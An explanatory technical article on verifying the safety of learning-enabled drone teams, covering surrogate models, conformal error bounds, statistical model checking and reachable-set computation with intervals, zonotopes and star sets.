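# Verifying the safety of multi-agent learning-enabled systems with surrogate models, reachable sets and statistical tests

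## The systems, the unsafe states and the question asked

A learning-enabled system is a machine or program with at least one part trained on data rather than written by hand. The trained part may find obstacles in a camera image, predict where a pedestrian will walk, or turn sensor readings into motor commands. Several such machines that share a space and react to one another form a learning-enabled multi-agent system. Lars Lindemann, a control researcher at ETH Zürich, and his team give autonomous driving, warehouses, wildfire prevention and earthquake recovery as examples in their project slides, *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*.

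Verifying the safety of such a team means producing evidence, by calculation or sampling, that it stays out of states its designers have ruled out. Engineers can sometimes calculate every state a system could reach if its equations of motion are short and known, but they mostly can't do this for a team of learned agents. Instead, they fit a simpler model to samples of the team's behaviour, calculate which states that model can reach, and use further samples to estimate how far the model differs from the team's actual behaviour.

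"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this work. Participants at a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop in February 2025 grouped definitions of safety by whether they concern the system's state, adversaries or people (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). Verification of drones and cars mostly concerns the state, so a drone team can pass every such check and still be open to hacking or frighten the people below.

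### Ten drones in a shared region

Suppose ten drones cross the same block of air in 50 time steps. Each drone's state is six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity. Stacking the states of all ten drones gives the joint state, a list of 60 numbers. In symbols, there are N = 10 agents with d = 6 state variables each, K = 50 steps, and xₖ is the joint state at step k. A run is one complete crossing by the whole team, and its record, x₁ to x₅₀, holds 50 × 60 = 3,000 numbers. The starting joint state x₀ counts as an input to the run, and no run starts with two drones already too close.

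A run is unsafe if any two drones come closer than 1 m. The unsafe set U therefore contains every joint state in which at least one pair is less than 1 m apart:

U = { x : ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ < 1 m for some pair i ≠ j },

where pᵢ is the position of drone i. Ten drones make 45 pairs, so checking a run means checking 45 × 50 = 2,250 distances. The smallest of these distances, minus 1 m, sums up the run in one number: +0.3 m if the closest pair kept 1.3 m apart, −0.2 m if it came within 0.8 m. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use numbers of this kind under the name robustness value. They compute them for requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always at least 1 m apart".

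The distance between drones is checked only at the 50 steps, so a near miss between steps can be missed. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds and two drones approach each other at 10 m/s, their distance shrinks by a metre from one check to the next. Engineers can shorten the steps or raise the 1 m threshold to allow for this movement.

In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) flew real drone teams of about this size, with up to eight quadrotors. Neural networks trained in simulation steered each drone separately. A network's input is the drone's own state plus the relative positions and velocities of some neighbours, and its output is the thrust of the four motors. The state has 18 numbers instead of the example's six because it includes orientation and spin. In simulation, drones using a "blind" version with no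 information about neighbours got close to their targets but could not avoid hitting each other.

Batra and colleagues call the trajectories of the full version "virtually collision-free". This fairly describes the runs they observed, but it is not an estimate of the probability of a collision in a new run.

To get such a number, engineers first have to say how a run comes about. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, write the process in three lines, which in the present notation are:

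yₖ = h(xₖ, wₖ)  
uₖ = π(y₀, …, yₖ)  
xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, vₖ)

The sensors h turn the joint state into readings yₖ, with noise wₖ. The controllers π turn all readings so far into motor commands uₖ. The physics f then moves the drones, with disturbances vₖ such as gusts of wind. The loop is closed because the commands change the state, and the new state changes the next readings. A bad reading at step 10 puts one drone slightly off course at step 11, its neighbours swerve at step 12, and by step 20 the whole formation may look different.

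A simulator is a program that runs this loop. Fan and colleagues define it as a function that takes a parameter and returns a trajectory, and they require that the same parameter always gives the same trajectory. All randomness therefore comes from the choice of parameter, which for the drones consists of the starting joint state and the lists of noise and disturbance values.

Simulators also simplify the physics. Batra and colleagues estimated their noise levels from real quadrotors but replaced the mechanics of a collision with a brief random push on both drones. This hardly matters for the 1 m rule, because the run became unsafe before the drones touched. Leaving out downwash, the air that a rotor pushes onto a drone below it, would be worse, because the simulated drones would fly safely through positions where real ones wobble.

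Lindemann and colleagues assume that the runs are independent samples. For every run, engineers draw a new starting state and new disturbances from the same distribution, regardless of how earlier runs went. Drones in the same run react to each other, so independence holds only between runs. A hundred runs therefore count as 100 samples, even though the data files contain 1,000 drone flights and 4,500 pairs. The assumption fails easily in practice, for instance if each flight starts where the last one ended, if all the flights take place on one windy afternoon, or if someone adjusts the controller halfway through testing.

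### A probability for a stated distribution

Let D be the distribution of starting states, sensor noise and disturbances, and let ε be the probability of failure that the designers are willing to tolerate. The safety question is whether

Pr[ xₖ ∈ U for some k from 1 to 50 ] ≤ ε when (x₀, v, w) follows D.

Fan et al. and Lindemann et al. instead ask whether a run meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − ε.

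A run is unsafe if even one pair comes too close at a single step. The probability ε is per run, so the risk over a day also depends on how often the team flies. If the true failure probability is 1% and the team makes 100 independent crossings in a day, the chance of at least one unsafe crossing that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The safety claim depends on the distribution D as well as on ε. Suppose that strong gusts hit one run in 200 and make half of those runs unsafe, while 0.1% of the calm runs are unsafe. The overall probability of an unsafe run is then about 0.35%, which is under a limit of 1%. In a stormier season, with gusts in one run in 20, the probability for the same drones and software rises to about 2.6%, which is over the limit. Fan and colleagues leave the choice of distribution to the user, so the user has to justify it.

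Engineers often ask a different question, the worst-case question of whether any run can be unsafe. It needs no probabilities, but it does need limits on the starting states and disturbances, since practically any drone team can become unsafe in arbitrarily strong gusts. A proof that no run within the limits is unsafe is stronger than any statistical result, because it means the failure probability is zero for every distribution within those limits. A "yes" is much less informative, since the answer is the same for a team that fails once in a billion runs and a team that fails once in three.

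Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks: finding disturbances that make the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification needs only one failing run to show that the system can fail, but a search that finds none doesn't show that the system is safe, since failing runs may be hard to find.

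Participants in the NSF workshop said that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in real use. They also said that worst-case guarantees are hard to get for large systems, and some worried that overestimating the worst case would produce machines so cautious that they become less safe.

Ordinary accuracy testing answers neither question. It measures how often a trained component is right on a fixed set of examples. In its call for research proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF warned that such a test gives only limited assurance under new conditions. In a closed loop, ten controllers running for 50 steps produce 500 outputs per run. If each output is wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the rest, then about 39% of runs contain at least one error. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish harmless errors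 from fatal ones. The errors also wouldn't be independent, because a wrong output moves the drone to a place where the training data may be sparse and the next output is more likely to be wrong.

### Why the equations are missing or unusable

Engineers often cannot analyse the three lines of the closed loop directly, because nobody can write out h. A formula for a camera would have to turn positions, light and dirt on the lens into millions of pixel values, and Lindemann and colleagues note that a usable description of such sensors is usually not available. They describe a similar problem with f for walking robots and for machines that move among people, because no good equations exist for how pedestrians behave. A supplier may also deliver π as a compiled program that customers can run but not read.

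A neural controller differs in that its formula is completely known, though very long. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so the time an exact method needs can rise steeply as the network grows. Their report covers the 2026 edition of a yearly comparison of tools for worst-case analysis of neural controllers. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, all with the equations supplied. One benchmark is a cart on a spring with four state variables. Another has two cars in one lane, described by six variables, and the tools must show that the rear car keeps its distance for five seconds after the front car brakes. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports tests on systems of similar size, including a car with four variables and an aircraft with six, whereas the ten drones have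 60.

The drones' interactions add to the difficulty of having many variables. If each of ten drones reacts to the six nearest of the other nine, it has 84 possible sets of neighbours, and its controller receives different drones' positions when that set changes. The ten drones together have up to 84¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. Many are geometrically impossible, but a worst-case analysis has to cover the rest.

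### Three tools and their origins

The indirect route needs a surrogate model, a reachable set and a statistical test. The surrogate is a simpler model fitted to sampled runs, with equations that a computer can analyse. The reachable set contains every state the surrogate can be in at a given time from any start in a region, including starts that were never sampled. A proof about the surrogate does not by itself show that the drones are safe, so the statistical test uses fresh runs of the drones to bound either the surrogate's error or the share of unsafe runs directly.

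Reachable sets are the standard tool of worst-case analysis, and the programs in the ARCH comparison compute them from given equations. Statistical model checking developed separately. Engineers run a system many times, record whether each run met the requirement, and apply a hypothesis test to the results. They only need to be able to execute the system, so the method also works on black boxes. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, trace much of the method to Håkan Younes's doctoral thesis, which drew on a sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald.

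Legay and Delahaye also warn that the method fails for systems that mix chance with choices that have no probabilities. If a human operator may send the drones left or right, and nobody can say how often, the probability of an unsafe run isn't a definite number. Someone has to fix the operator's choices or assign probabilities to them before sampling can begin.

Fan and colleagues introduced surrogates to this line of work in 2020. They kept the robustness value of each run, rather than just a yes or no, and trained a surrogate to predict it from the simulator's inputs. They then bounded the prediction error with conformal inference, which uses the ranks of past errors and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. Their case studies included a lane-keeping assistant and an F-16 autopilot, but no teams of interacting agents.

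Their surrogate predicts one number per run, not the system's path. Later researchers also added the error bound to reachable sets, and *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes this as the typical use of conformal prediction in the area. For example, in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) put a conformal error interval around unknown dynamics at each time step, then use reachability to check whether the system stays safe within those intervals. They tested the method on drone control, among other tasks.

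Public funding began in 2023, when NSF started its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call offered $20 million over two years and required applicants to state the environmental assumptions under which their safety properties hold. NSF put $10.9 million into the first round of awards.

Lindemann's multi-agent project belongs to this programme. In the slides, his team describe single learning-enabled agents as fairly well understood and the design of safe teams as an open problem. They state that symbolic verification, which works through the equations, does not scale to such teams. They propose to verify distributed surrogate models, which presumably means splitting the surrogate among agents or groups of agents, and to quantify the surrogates' error statistically. The plan depends on realistic data that are easy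 to generate, and the team point to QuadSwarm, a simulator of drone swarms, as a source.

NSF lists several papers under the project's award. One introduces a logic for stating requirements on teams, for example that every drone must sense at least two neighbours able to help it. Another presents a method for checking drone swarms during flight, when their behaviour may differ from the simulator's. The method's guarantees hold only if engineers can put an upper limit on the statistical distance between the swarm's actual and simulated behaviour.

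## Surrogate models and their error

Fan and colleagues define two limits on a surrogate's error, one without exceptions and one that holds with a stated probability. Let θ stand for a run's starting joint state, noise and disturbances, m(θ) for its safety margin (the smallest distance between any two drones, minus 1 m), and m̂(θ) for the margin that the surrogate predicts. The surrogate is a δ-surrogate if

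|m(θ) − m̂(θ)| ≤ δ for every possible θ,

and a (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate if

Pr[ |m(θ) − m̂(θ)| ≤ δ ] ≥ 1 − ε when θ follows D.

If δ is 0.2 m and a δ-surrogate predicts a margin of 0.5 m, the real margin is at least 0.3 m in every run. With a probabilistic surrogate and ε = 1%, the real margin can fall below 0.3 m by any amount in up to one run in 100, and those may well be the runs that matter for safety. For example, a surrogate that predicts 0.5 m for every run can satisfy the probabilistic definition even if the drones collide in 0.8% of runs.

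Neither definition requires δ to be small. Any surrogate whose error is finite everywhere is a δ-surrogate for some δ, so the label is useful only when δ is smaller than the predicted margins.

Fan and colleagues note that δ-surrogates are generally hard to obtain. Sampling measures the error only at the sampled values of θ, and 10,000 runs with errors below 0.2 m don't rule out a narrow region between them where the error is 3 m. To rule it out, engineers would need to know how fast m and m̂ can change, and test a grid fine enough that the error can't grow much between points. The starting states of ten drones have 60 dimensions, and a grid with only two values per dimension has 2⁶⁰ points, or about 10¹⁸.

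The probabilistic version concerns only a share of runs, which a random sample can estimate in any number of dimensions. Likewise, a poll of 1,000 voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one. A narrow bad region still affects the result, but only in proportion to its probability. Conformal inference then uses the sampled errors to compute δ for a chosen ε.

### What a surrogate can replace

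Fan and colleagues fitted their surrogate for the safety margin with quadratic polynomials, neural networks and Gaussian processes (a regression method that also estimates its own uncertainty at each point). Engineers can replace other parts of the system too. For the ten drones, the options look like this:

| Surrogate for | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| the next state | 60 numbers | 60 numbers |
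| the whole run | 60 numbers | 3,000 numbers |
| the safety margin | 60 numbers, plus noise and disturbances | 1 number |
| one drone's controller | the states of the drone and its neighbours | 4 motor commands |
| perception | the true state | an image, or an estimate of the state |

A next-state model combines sensors, controllers and physics in one function. Engineers can apply it from any starting state for any number of steps and compute a reachable set after each step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* describes a related use, in which a program called VELM learns its environment as symbolic formulas, computes reachable sets from them and keeps a learning agent inside the states that it has verified. However, a next-state model's errors build up from step to step. The model also assumes that the next state depends only on the current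 one, although a drone's controller may use every reading since take-off.

A whole-run model predicts all 50 steps in one pass through the network. Engineers can't extend it to step 51 without more training, and the network gets big. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) modelled a single quadcopter with 12 state variables over 100 steps, or 1,200 outputs. They found this impractical to learn directly, so their network predicted every second step and a fixed interpolation filled in the others. A whole-run model's only input is the starting state, so a gust halfway through the run can't affect the prediction, and the gust's whole effect ends up in the residual.

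A surrogate for the safety margin is the smallest of the five, and an optimiser can search it for the lowest margin in a region of starting states. But engineers can't tell from a predicted margin of −0.2 m which drones came too close, or when. If the designers add a no-fly zone to the requirements, they need a new surrogate.

Replacing only the controller with a surrogate lets verification still use the known physics. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) started from controllers that take camera images with thousands of pixels, far too many for verification tools. They trained small networks to imitate these controllers using position and velocity directly, and verified the small networks together with the known equations of motion. They bounded the error either as the distance between the two systems' paths or as the difference between the two controllers' commands.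 They computed both bounds from samples, because finding the true maximum would mean solving an optimisation problem over all images. The method needs the equations of motion and training images labelled with the true state, for example from a test facility with extra positioning sensors. They tested it on three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, none of which had several agents.

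The perception system is the hardest part to describe mathematically, so it is a natural part to replace. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) treats perception, controller and dynamics as separate functions, so engineers can replace perception alone. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces it with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images. This generator turns an aircraft's position on a taxiway into a plausible camera image and passes it to the real controller. The generator and controller together have only a few inputs, so existing tools can verify them. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so the paper also measures how many plausible images the generator captures. *Bridging Dimensions* objects that the result depends heavily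 on assuming the generator is accurate, which nobody can guarantee.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid generating images. They describe the output of perception as y = g(x) + v, where g(x) is the true value of what the controller needs, such as a car's position in its lane, and v is the error. Verification then needs only a bound on v. This seems a better trade-off than generating images, since engineers can measure v directly in tests, though it doesn't explain why the errors occur. A single bound would have to be wide enough for the worst conditions, such as high speeds that blur camera images, so the team calculate separate bounds for different regions of the state space.

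### Simulators, digital twins and proven abstractions

A simulator also stands in for the real drones, but its code is usually too complicated for reachability tools, so engineers run it rather than analyse it. The surrogate is a second stand-in, fitted to the simulator's output. In their 2024 paper, Hashemi and colleagues use "digital twin" for any model that can generate trajectories, which is to say a simulator. Elsewhere the term often means a simulator that operators keep updating with data from one particular machine.

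Using both a simulator and a surrogate introduces two errors, one between the real drones and the simulator and another between the simulator and the surrogate. Residuals from simulated runs measure only the second. A surrogate can match its simulator to the centimetre and still mispredict how real drones move in downwash if the simulator doesn't model it.

An abstraction with proven error is derived from equations instead of samples. A common type is the Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the remaining error. For instance, sin(x) lies within x ± 0.021 for every x between −0.5 and 0.5. A δ-surrogate would have to offer this kind of guarantee, but engineers can get it only where they have a formula.

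*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates from data how often a car's perception system detects an obstacle, then uses confidence intervals to make the estimate cautious. With high probability, verification with this model does not overestimate the real car's safety. An ordinary surrogate, by contrast, may overestimate the distance between two drones as easily as underestimate it.

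### Predicting one step or the whole run

Next-state models are prone to compounding error, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Let F be the surrogate, G the system's true one-step behaviour, and η the largest error F makes in a single step from a true state. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of F, the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two inputs. The error eₖ after k steps then satisfies

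eₖ₊₁ = ‖F(x̂ₖ) − G(xₖ)‖ ≤ ‖F(x̂ₖ) − F(xₖ)‖ + ‖F(xₖ) − G(xₖ)‖ ≤ L·eₖ + η.

The first term is the old error, stretched by up to L, and the second is the new error. If the start is exact, adding these up over K steps gives

e_K ≤ η(1 + L + … + Lᴷ⁻¹) = η(Lᴷ − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1.

With a one-step error of 1 cm, the error after 50 steps is at most 10 cm if L = 0.9, 50 cm if L = 1, and 11.6 m if L = 1.1. Real errors may partly cancel, but *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) notes that researchers often observe multiplicative growth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a growth rate of the same form and warns that a program that plans its actions inside a learned model may exploit the model's errors.

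*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed predicting the result of a whole sequence of actions directly. However, *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proved for linear systems that repeating a one-step model gives the lowest error in the long run if the model receives the full state. A direct model has to learn separate parameters for every future step, while a one-step model learns one set and reuses it, since the same rule applies each time. When the model receives only part of the state, the direct model can be much less biased.

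The drones' joint state probably doesn't fully determine what happens next, because the six numbers describing each drone leave out motor speeds and anything stored in the controllers' memory. That favours whole-run models, although the theorem doesn't cover drones, whose dynamics aren't linear.

Researchers have alternated between modelling the whole run at once and splitting it into parts. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, found whole-run models hard to train and instead chained together models of shorter fragments. The statistical guarantee still holds, because the chain is one fixed function from starting state to run, and its residuals include any compounded error. The 2024 paper returned to a single network, with training times between 25 minutes and about two hours. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi,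 Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) split the run into segments and trained a small, separate network to predict each one directly from x₀, so errors don't compound from one segment to the next. For a 27-variable car powertrain over 4,000 steps, they trained 400 networks and interpolated between them.

### Training for the worst few per cent

Most surrogates are trained to minimise the mean squared error over the training runs. This suits verification poorly, because the safety bound depends on a high quantile of the error, such as the value that 95% of runs stay below (the 95% quantile). Suppose one surrogate is off by 0.1 m in 90 runs out of 100 and by 1 m in the other ten, while another is off by 0.4 m in every run. The first has the lower mean squared error, 0.109 m² against 0.16 m², but its 95% quantile is 1 m against 0.4 m, so engineers would need a safety margin 2.5 times as wide around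 its predictions. Residuals like those of the first surrogate, with a few far larger than the rest, are called heavy-tailed.

The 2024 paper by Hashemi and colleagues trains for the quantile directly. A run of the ten drones has J = 3,000 numbers, and Rʲ is the absolute error in the j-th. Each gets a positive scaling factor αⱼ, since errors in metres and in metres per second aren't comparable, and the run's score is the largest scaled error:

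R = max(α₁R¹, …, α_J Rᴶ).

Training adjusts the network, the scaling factors and an extra number q, which should end up at the (1 − ε)-quantile of the scores. The first part of the loss puts it there:

ℒ₁ = Σᵢ [ (1 − ε)·max(Rᵢ − q, 0) + ε·max(q − Rᵢ, 0) ],

where Rᵢ is the score of training run i. With ε = 5%, each unit by which a score exceeds q costs 0.95, and each unit by which it falls short costs 0.05. If 95 of 100 scores are below q and five are above, raising q slightly adds 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 per unit and saves 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. The two balance, so q stays at the 95% quantile.

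The second part makes the bound tight:

ℒ₂ = q(1/α₁ + … + 1/α_J).

If a run's score is at most q, the error in its j-th predicted number is at most q/αⱼ, and ℒ₂ is the sum of these bounds. Minimising q alone would fail because training could shrink every αⱼ, and therefore every score, to zero without improving any prediction. The full loss is cℒ₁ + ℒ₂, with c large enough to keep q close to the true quantile.

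The paper compares the two losses on a system with two state variables, using networks of the same size and 100,000 training runs. The quantile loss produced tighter bounds, but some of the gain may come from the scaling factors, which were part of the training in one case and fixed beforehand in the other.

Hashemi and colleagues also add a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant. Without this penalty, approximation errors in the reachability calculation can grow until the bounds are useless. If each of four layers can triple the distance between two inputs, the simplest estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant is 3⁴ = 81, and a 10 cm range of starting positions can grow to up to 8.1 m under that estimate.

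*Bridging Dimensions* balances accuracy against a low Lipschitz constant by comparing the gradients of the two objectives at each training step. If one change can improve both, training follows the direction halfway between the gradients. Otherwise, it follows a direction that improves accuracy and, to a first approximation, does not change the Lipschitz constant.

### Two drones meet head-on

A low Lipschitz constant makes a surrogate less accurate when the real system is very sensitive to its starting state. For example, two drones are flying straight at each other. The first passes 1 m to the left of the centre line if it starts even slightly left of it, and 1 m to the right if it starts slightly right. The other drone takes the opposite side, so they are always 2 m apart when they pass, and both outcomes are safe.

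Neural networks are usually continuous functions, so the surrogate can't jump from one side to the other. Close to the centre line it has to predict something in between, and for some input it predicts both drones in the same place. However much data it is trained on, a continuous surrogate is off by about 1 m or more somewhere, so a δ-surrogate needs a δ of at least about 1 m.

A probabilistic surrogate can do better by making the transition steep. If starting positions are spread evenly over 5 cm on either side of the line, a surrogate with a Lipschitz constant of 40 is in transition for half of them. Reducing that share to 1% requires a constant of 2,000, but the penalty discourages such large constants.

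Sensor noise makes the problem worse. If noise rather than the starting position determines who passes left, even a perfectly steep surrogate of the starting state can't predict which side each agent will take. Predicting "left" is then correct in half the runs and 2 m off in the rest, while predicting the middle is 1 m off every time. The middle has a lower mean squared error (1 m² against 2 m²) and a lower 95% quantile of error, so using the quantile loss doesn't solve the problem.

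Researchers in autonomous driving know this effect well. The review *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction For Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019) warns that a model with a single output may predict the average of two manoeuvres because this reduces its error. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows a model predicting a path roughly halfway between going straight and turning right.

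Averaging causes a false alarm for the two drones, but it can also hide a real danger. Suppose the oncoming drone is replaced with a pole, and two other drones hover 1.5 m to the left and right of the pole. The real drone goes round the pole at a distance of 1 m and comes within 0.5 m of one of the hovering drones, which is unsafe. In the surrogate, the drone flies straight through the pole, 1.5 m from both hovering drones, so the surrogate predicts a safe run.

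Average error is a bad way to detect this. If 2% of runs contain such an encounter and have an error of 1 m, while the other runs have an error of 5 cm, the mean error is about 7 cm. The 95% quantile is 5 cm, the same as it would be without the encounters, but the 99% quantile is 1 m. Engineers should therefore take the largest error within each run, since uneventful steps would lower an average, and use a quantile high enough to include rare encounters.

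The error is large, but its size doesn't reveal its cause. In repeated runs from nearly the same start, the signed residuals cluster around +1 m and −1 m, with almost none near zero. Their mean is zero, so the model looks unbiased, and taking absolute values merges the two clusters into one. Engineers can also measure the distance from the predicted run to the nearest of many real runs with the same start. This distance is small for ordinary noise, but here it stays at 1 m however many runs they collect.

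Plotting the errors is worthwhile even without a suspected cause. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that prediction errors on real driving data fall into two groups, one small and one large. The large errors make up between 5.9% and 42.3% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The obvious fix is a surrogate with several outputs. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Topological Invariance for Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2020) uses a predictor that returns several joint paths for all vehicles, one for each likely way of passing each other. Engineers could then score a run by its distance to the nearest predicted path, and verify a separate tube around each path instead of one wide tube that includes the collision in the middle. However, each independent head-on encounter doubles the number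 of possible outcomes, so five in one run have 2⁵ = 32. If each of the 45 pairs could pass either way, there would be up to 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

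## Reachable sets and how they are computed

A surrogate has equations that a computer can apply to a whole set of starting states at once, even if the set has infinitely many members. Let F be a surrogate for the next state and X₀ the set of starting states. The forward reachable sets are

R₀ = X₀ and Rₖ₊₁ = { F(x) : x in Rₖ },

so Rₖ contains exactly the states that the surrogate can be in after k steps. R₁ to R_K together form the flowpipe. If F also takes disturbances as an input, Rₖ₊₁ includes the result of every disturbance within the stated limits. The backward reachable set Bₖ contains every state from which the surrogate gets into the unsafe set U after k steps.

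Suppose a drone flies along a line at constant speed. It starts between 0 and 1 m, its speed is between 2 and 3 m/s, and each step lasts one second. It is then between 2 and 4 m after one step and between 4 and 7 m after two. If everything from 6.5 to 8 m is unsafe, the flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set at step 2. B₂ contains the starting states for which the position plus twice the speed is between 6.5 and 8. A speed limit of 2.7 m/s would therefore keep the drone out of the unsafe set at both steps, because it could reach at most 6.4 m.

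Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute both forward and backward reachable sets for networks that carry a memory from step to step. They prefer forward sets for checking safety because the starting set is usually much smaller than the whole state space. If the check fails, they use backward sets to find the starting states of the unsafe runs.

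With a whole-run surrogate, the program passes X₀ through the network once and gets a set of complete runs. Unlike 50 separate sets, this set records which states belong to the same run.

### What an over-approximation can prove

Computing Rₖ exactly often takes too long, so programs usually compute an over-approximation Cₖ, which contains all of Rₖ and possibly more. If Cₖ and U have no state in common, then neither do Rₖ and U. If this holds at all K steps, no run of the surrogate from X₀ is unsafe.

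If Cₖ overlaps U, the system may still be unable to reach any of the shared states. Suppose a program returns 4 to 7.5 m for the drone's second step. That range includes a wall at 7.2 m, which the drone can't reach, as well as a wall at 6.8 m, which it can. The program reports an overlap for either wall, so engineers have to compute a tighter set or find an actual unsafe run to tell the cases apart.

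With over-approximate reachable sets, the verification tool NNV first returns "safe" or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", it simulates runs from random initial states and changes the result to "unsafe" if one of them violates the safety property (Tran, Yang and colleagues, *NNV*, 2020). With exact sets, it can return "unsafe" directly and list every initial state that leads to a violation.

A safety proof applies only to the model analysed. Tran and colleagues tested a neural cruise control that has to keep its distance after the car in front brakes. They first used a linear model of the two cars, the same one used to train the controller. With this model, they used NNV to prove the system safe if the front car started at 29 to 30 m/s. When they added a small friction term to the model, NNV found unsafe runs in every speed range they tried, including this one.

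### Pushing a set through a ReLU network

Surrogates in this work are often networks with the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix, adds constants and applies ReLU to each result. A program can compute the network's output set by using the output set of each layer as the input set of the next. Most kinds of set are easy to multiply by a matrix, but ReLU is harder to apply because it bends the set wherever one of its inputs changes sign.

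A tiny network is enough to compare the methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

Up to x = 1, the second term is zero and f(x) = x. Above x = 1, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1].

| Method | Computed range of f |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] |
| Intervals, starting set in two pieces | [0, 2] |
| Intervals, starting set in four pieces | [0, 1.5] |
| Zonotope | [0, 1.5] |
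| Approximate star set | [0, 1] |
| Exact star set | [0, 1] |

Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the computed range for the difference runs from 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2. The difference cannot be −1, because the first term would need x = 0 and the second x = 2. The computed range includes −1 anyway because intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

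A zonotope does record this. It is a set of the form

{ c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ : every aᵢ is between −1 and 1 },

with a centre c and fixed vectors vᵢ. Numbers that depend on the same input share a coefficient. In the example, x = 1 + a₁, and the first term is also 1 + a₁ because x is never negative. The second term is ReLU(a₁), whose graph has a bend at zero. The program encloses that graph in a parallelogram and adds a new coefficient for the position within it:

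ReLU(x − 1) = 0.25 + 0.5a₁ + 0.25a₂.

Subtracting gives f = 0.75 + 0.5a₁ − 0.25a₂, which ranges from 0 to 1.5. The excess comes from points in the parallelogram that aren't on the graph.

A star set has the same form, but linear constraints can tie the coefficients to each other. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use these constraints to replace the parallelogram with a smaller triangle. If a₂ now stands for ReLU(x − 1) itself, the triangle is

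a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ a₁ and a₂ ≤ (a₁ + 1)/2.

Then f = 1 + a₁ − a₂. The second constraint gives f ≤ 1, and the third gives f ≥ (1 + a₁)/2 ≥ 0. This approximate star gives the true range of f without any splitting, but it is still an over-approximation. At x = 1 it allows every f between 0.5 and 1, although the only true value is 1. The check could therefore reject a safety rule about x and f together even though the rule holds.

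An exact star method instead splits the set at the bend, x = 1. One star covers x ≤ 1, where f = x, and another covers x ≥ 1, where f = 1. Together, the two stars contain exactly the pairs of x and f that can occur.

### What exactness costs

Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of stars, so m such neurons can produce up to 2ᵐ stars, or about 10¹⁵ when m is 50. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the actual number is usually much smaller. The approximate method keeps a single star per layer and adds one variable and three constraints for each of these neurons.

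NNV's developers compared the methods on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For one safety property, exact stars showed in 1,371 seconds that 42 networks were safe and three were unsafe. Approximate stars proved 29 networks safe in 52 seconds. Zonotopes took three seconds, but they proved only two networks safe and returned "unknown" for most networks, which made them of little use for verification here. They can work well when the starting set is very small.

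Zonotopes take less storage than stars. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) puts a zonotope's description at around ten numbers for a vehicle system, and a star's at around 100,000.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes relaxed stars, which are even larger than approximate stars, by an adjustable amount. Zhang and Xu's method falls between the exact and approximate ones because it treats only some neurons exactly. If a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the triangle around its graph has an area of −lu/2. They rank neurons by this area, keep the exact graph for those with the largest areas and use triangles for the rest.

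In the test system, two carts joined by springs, three neurons could receive either positive or negative inputs at step 2, and nine could by step 5. So few neurons were easy to treat exactly. A system of ten drones over 50 steps would have far more of them.

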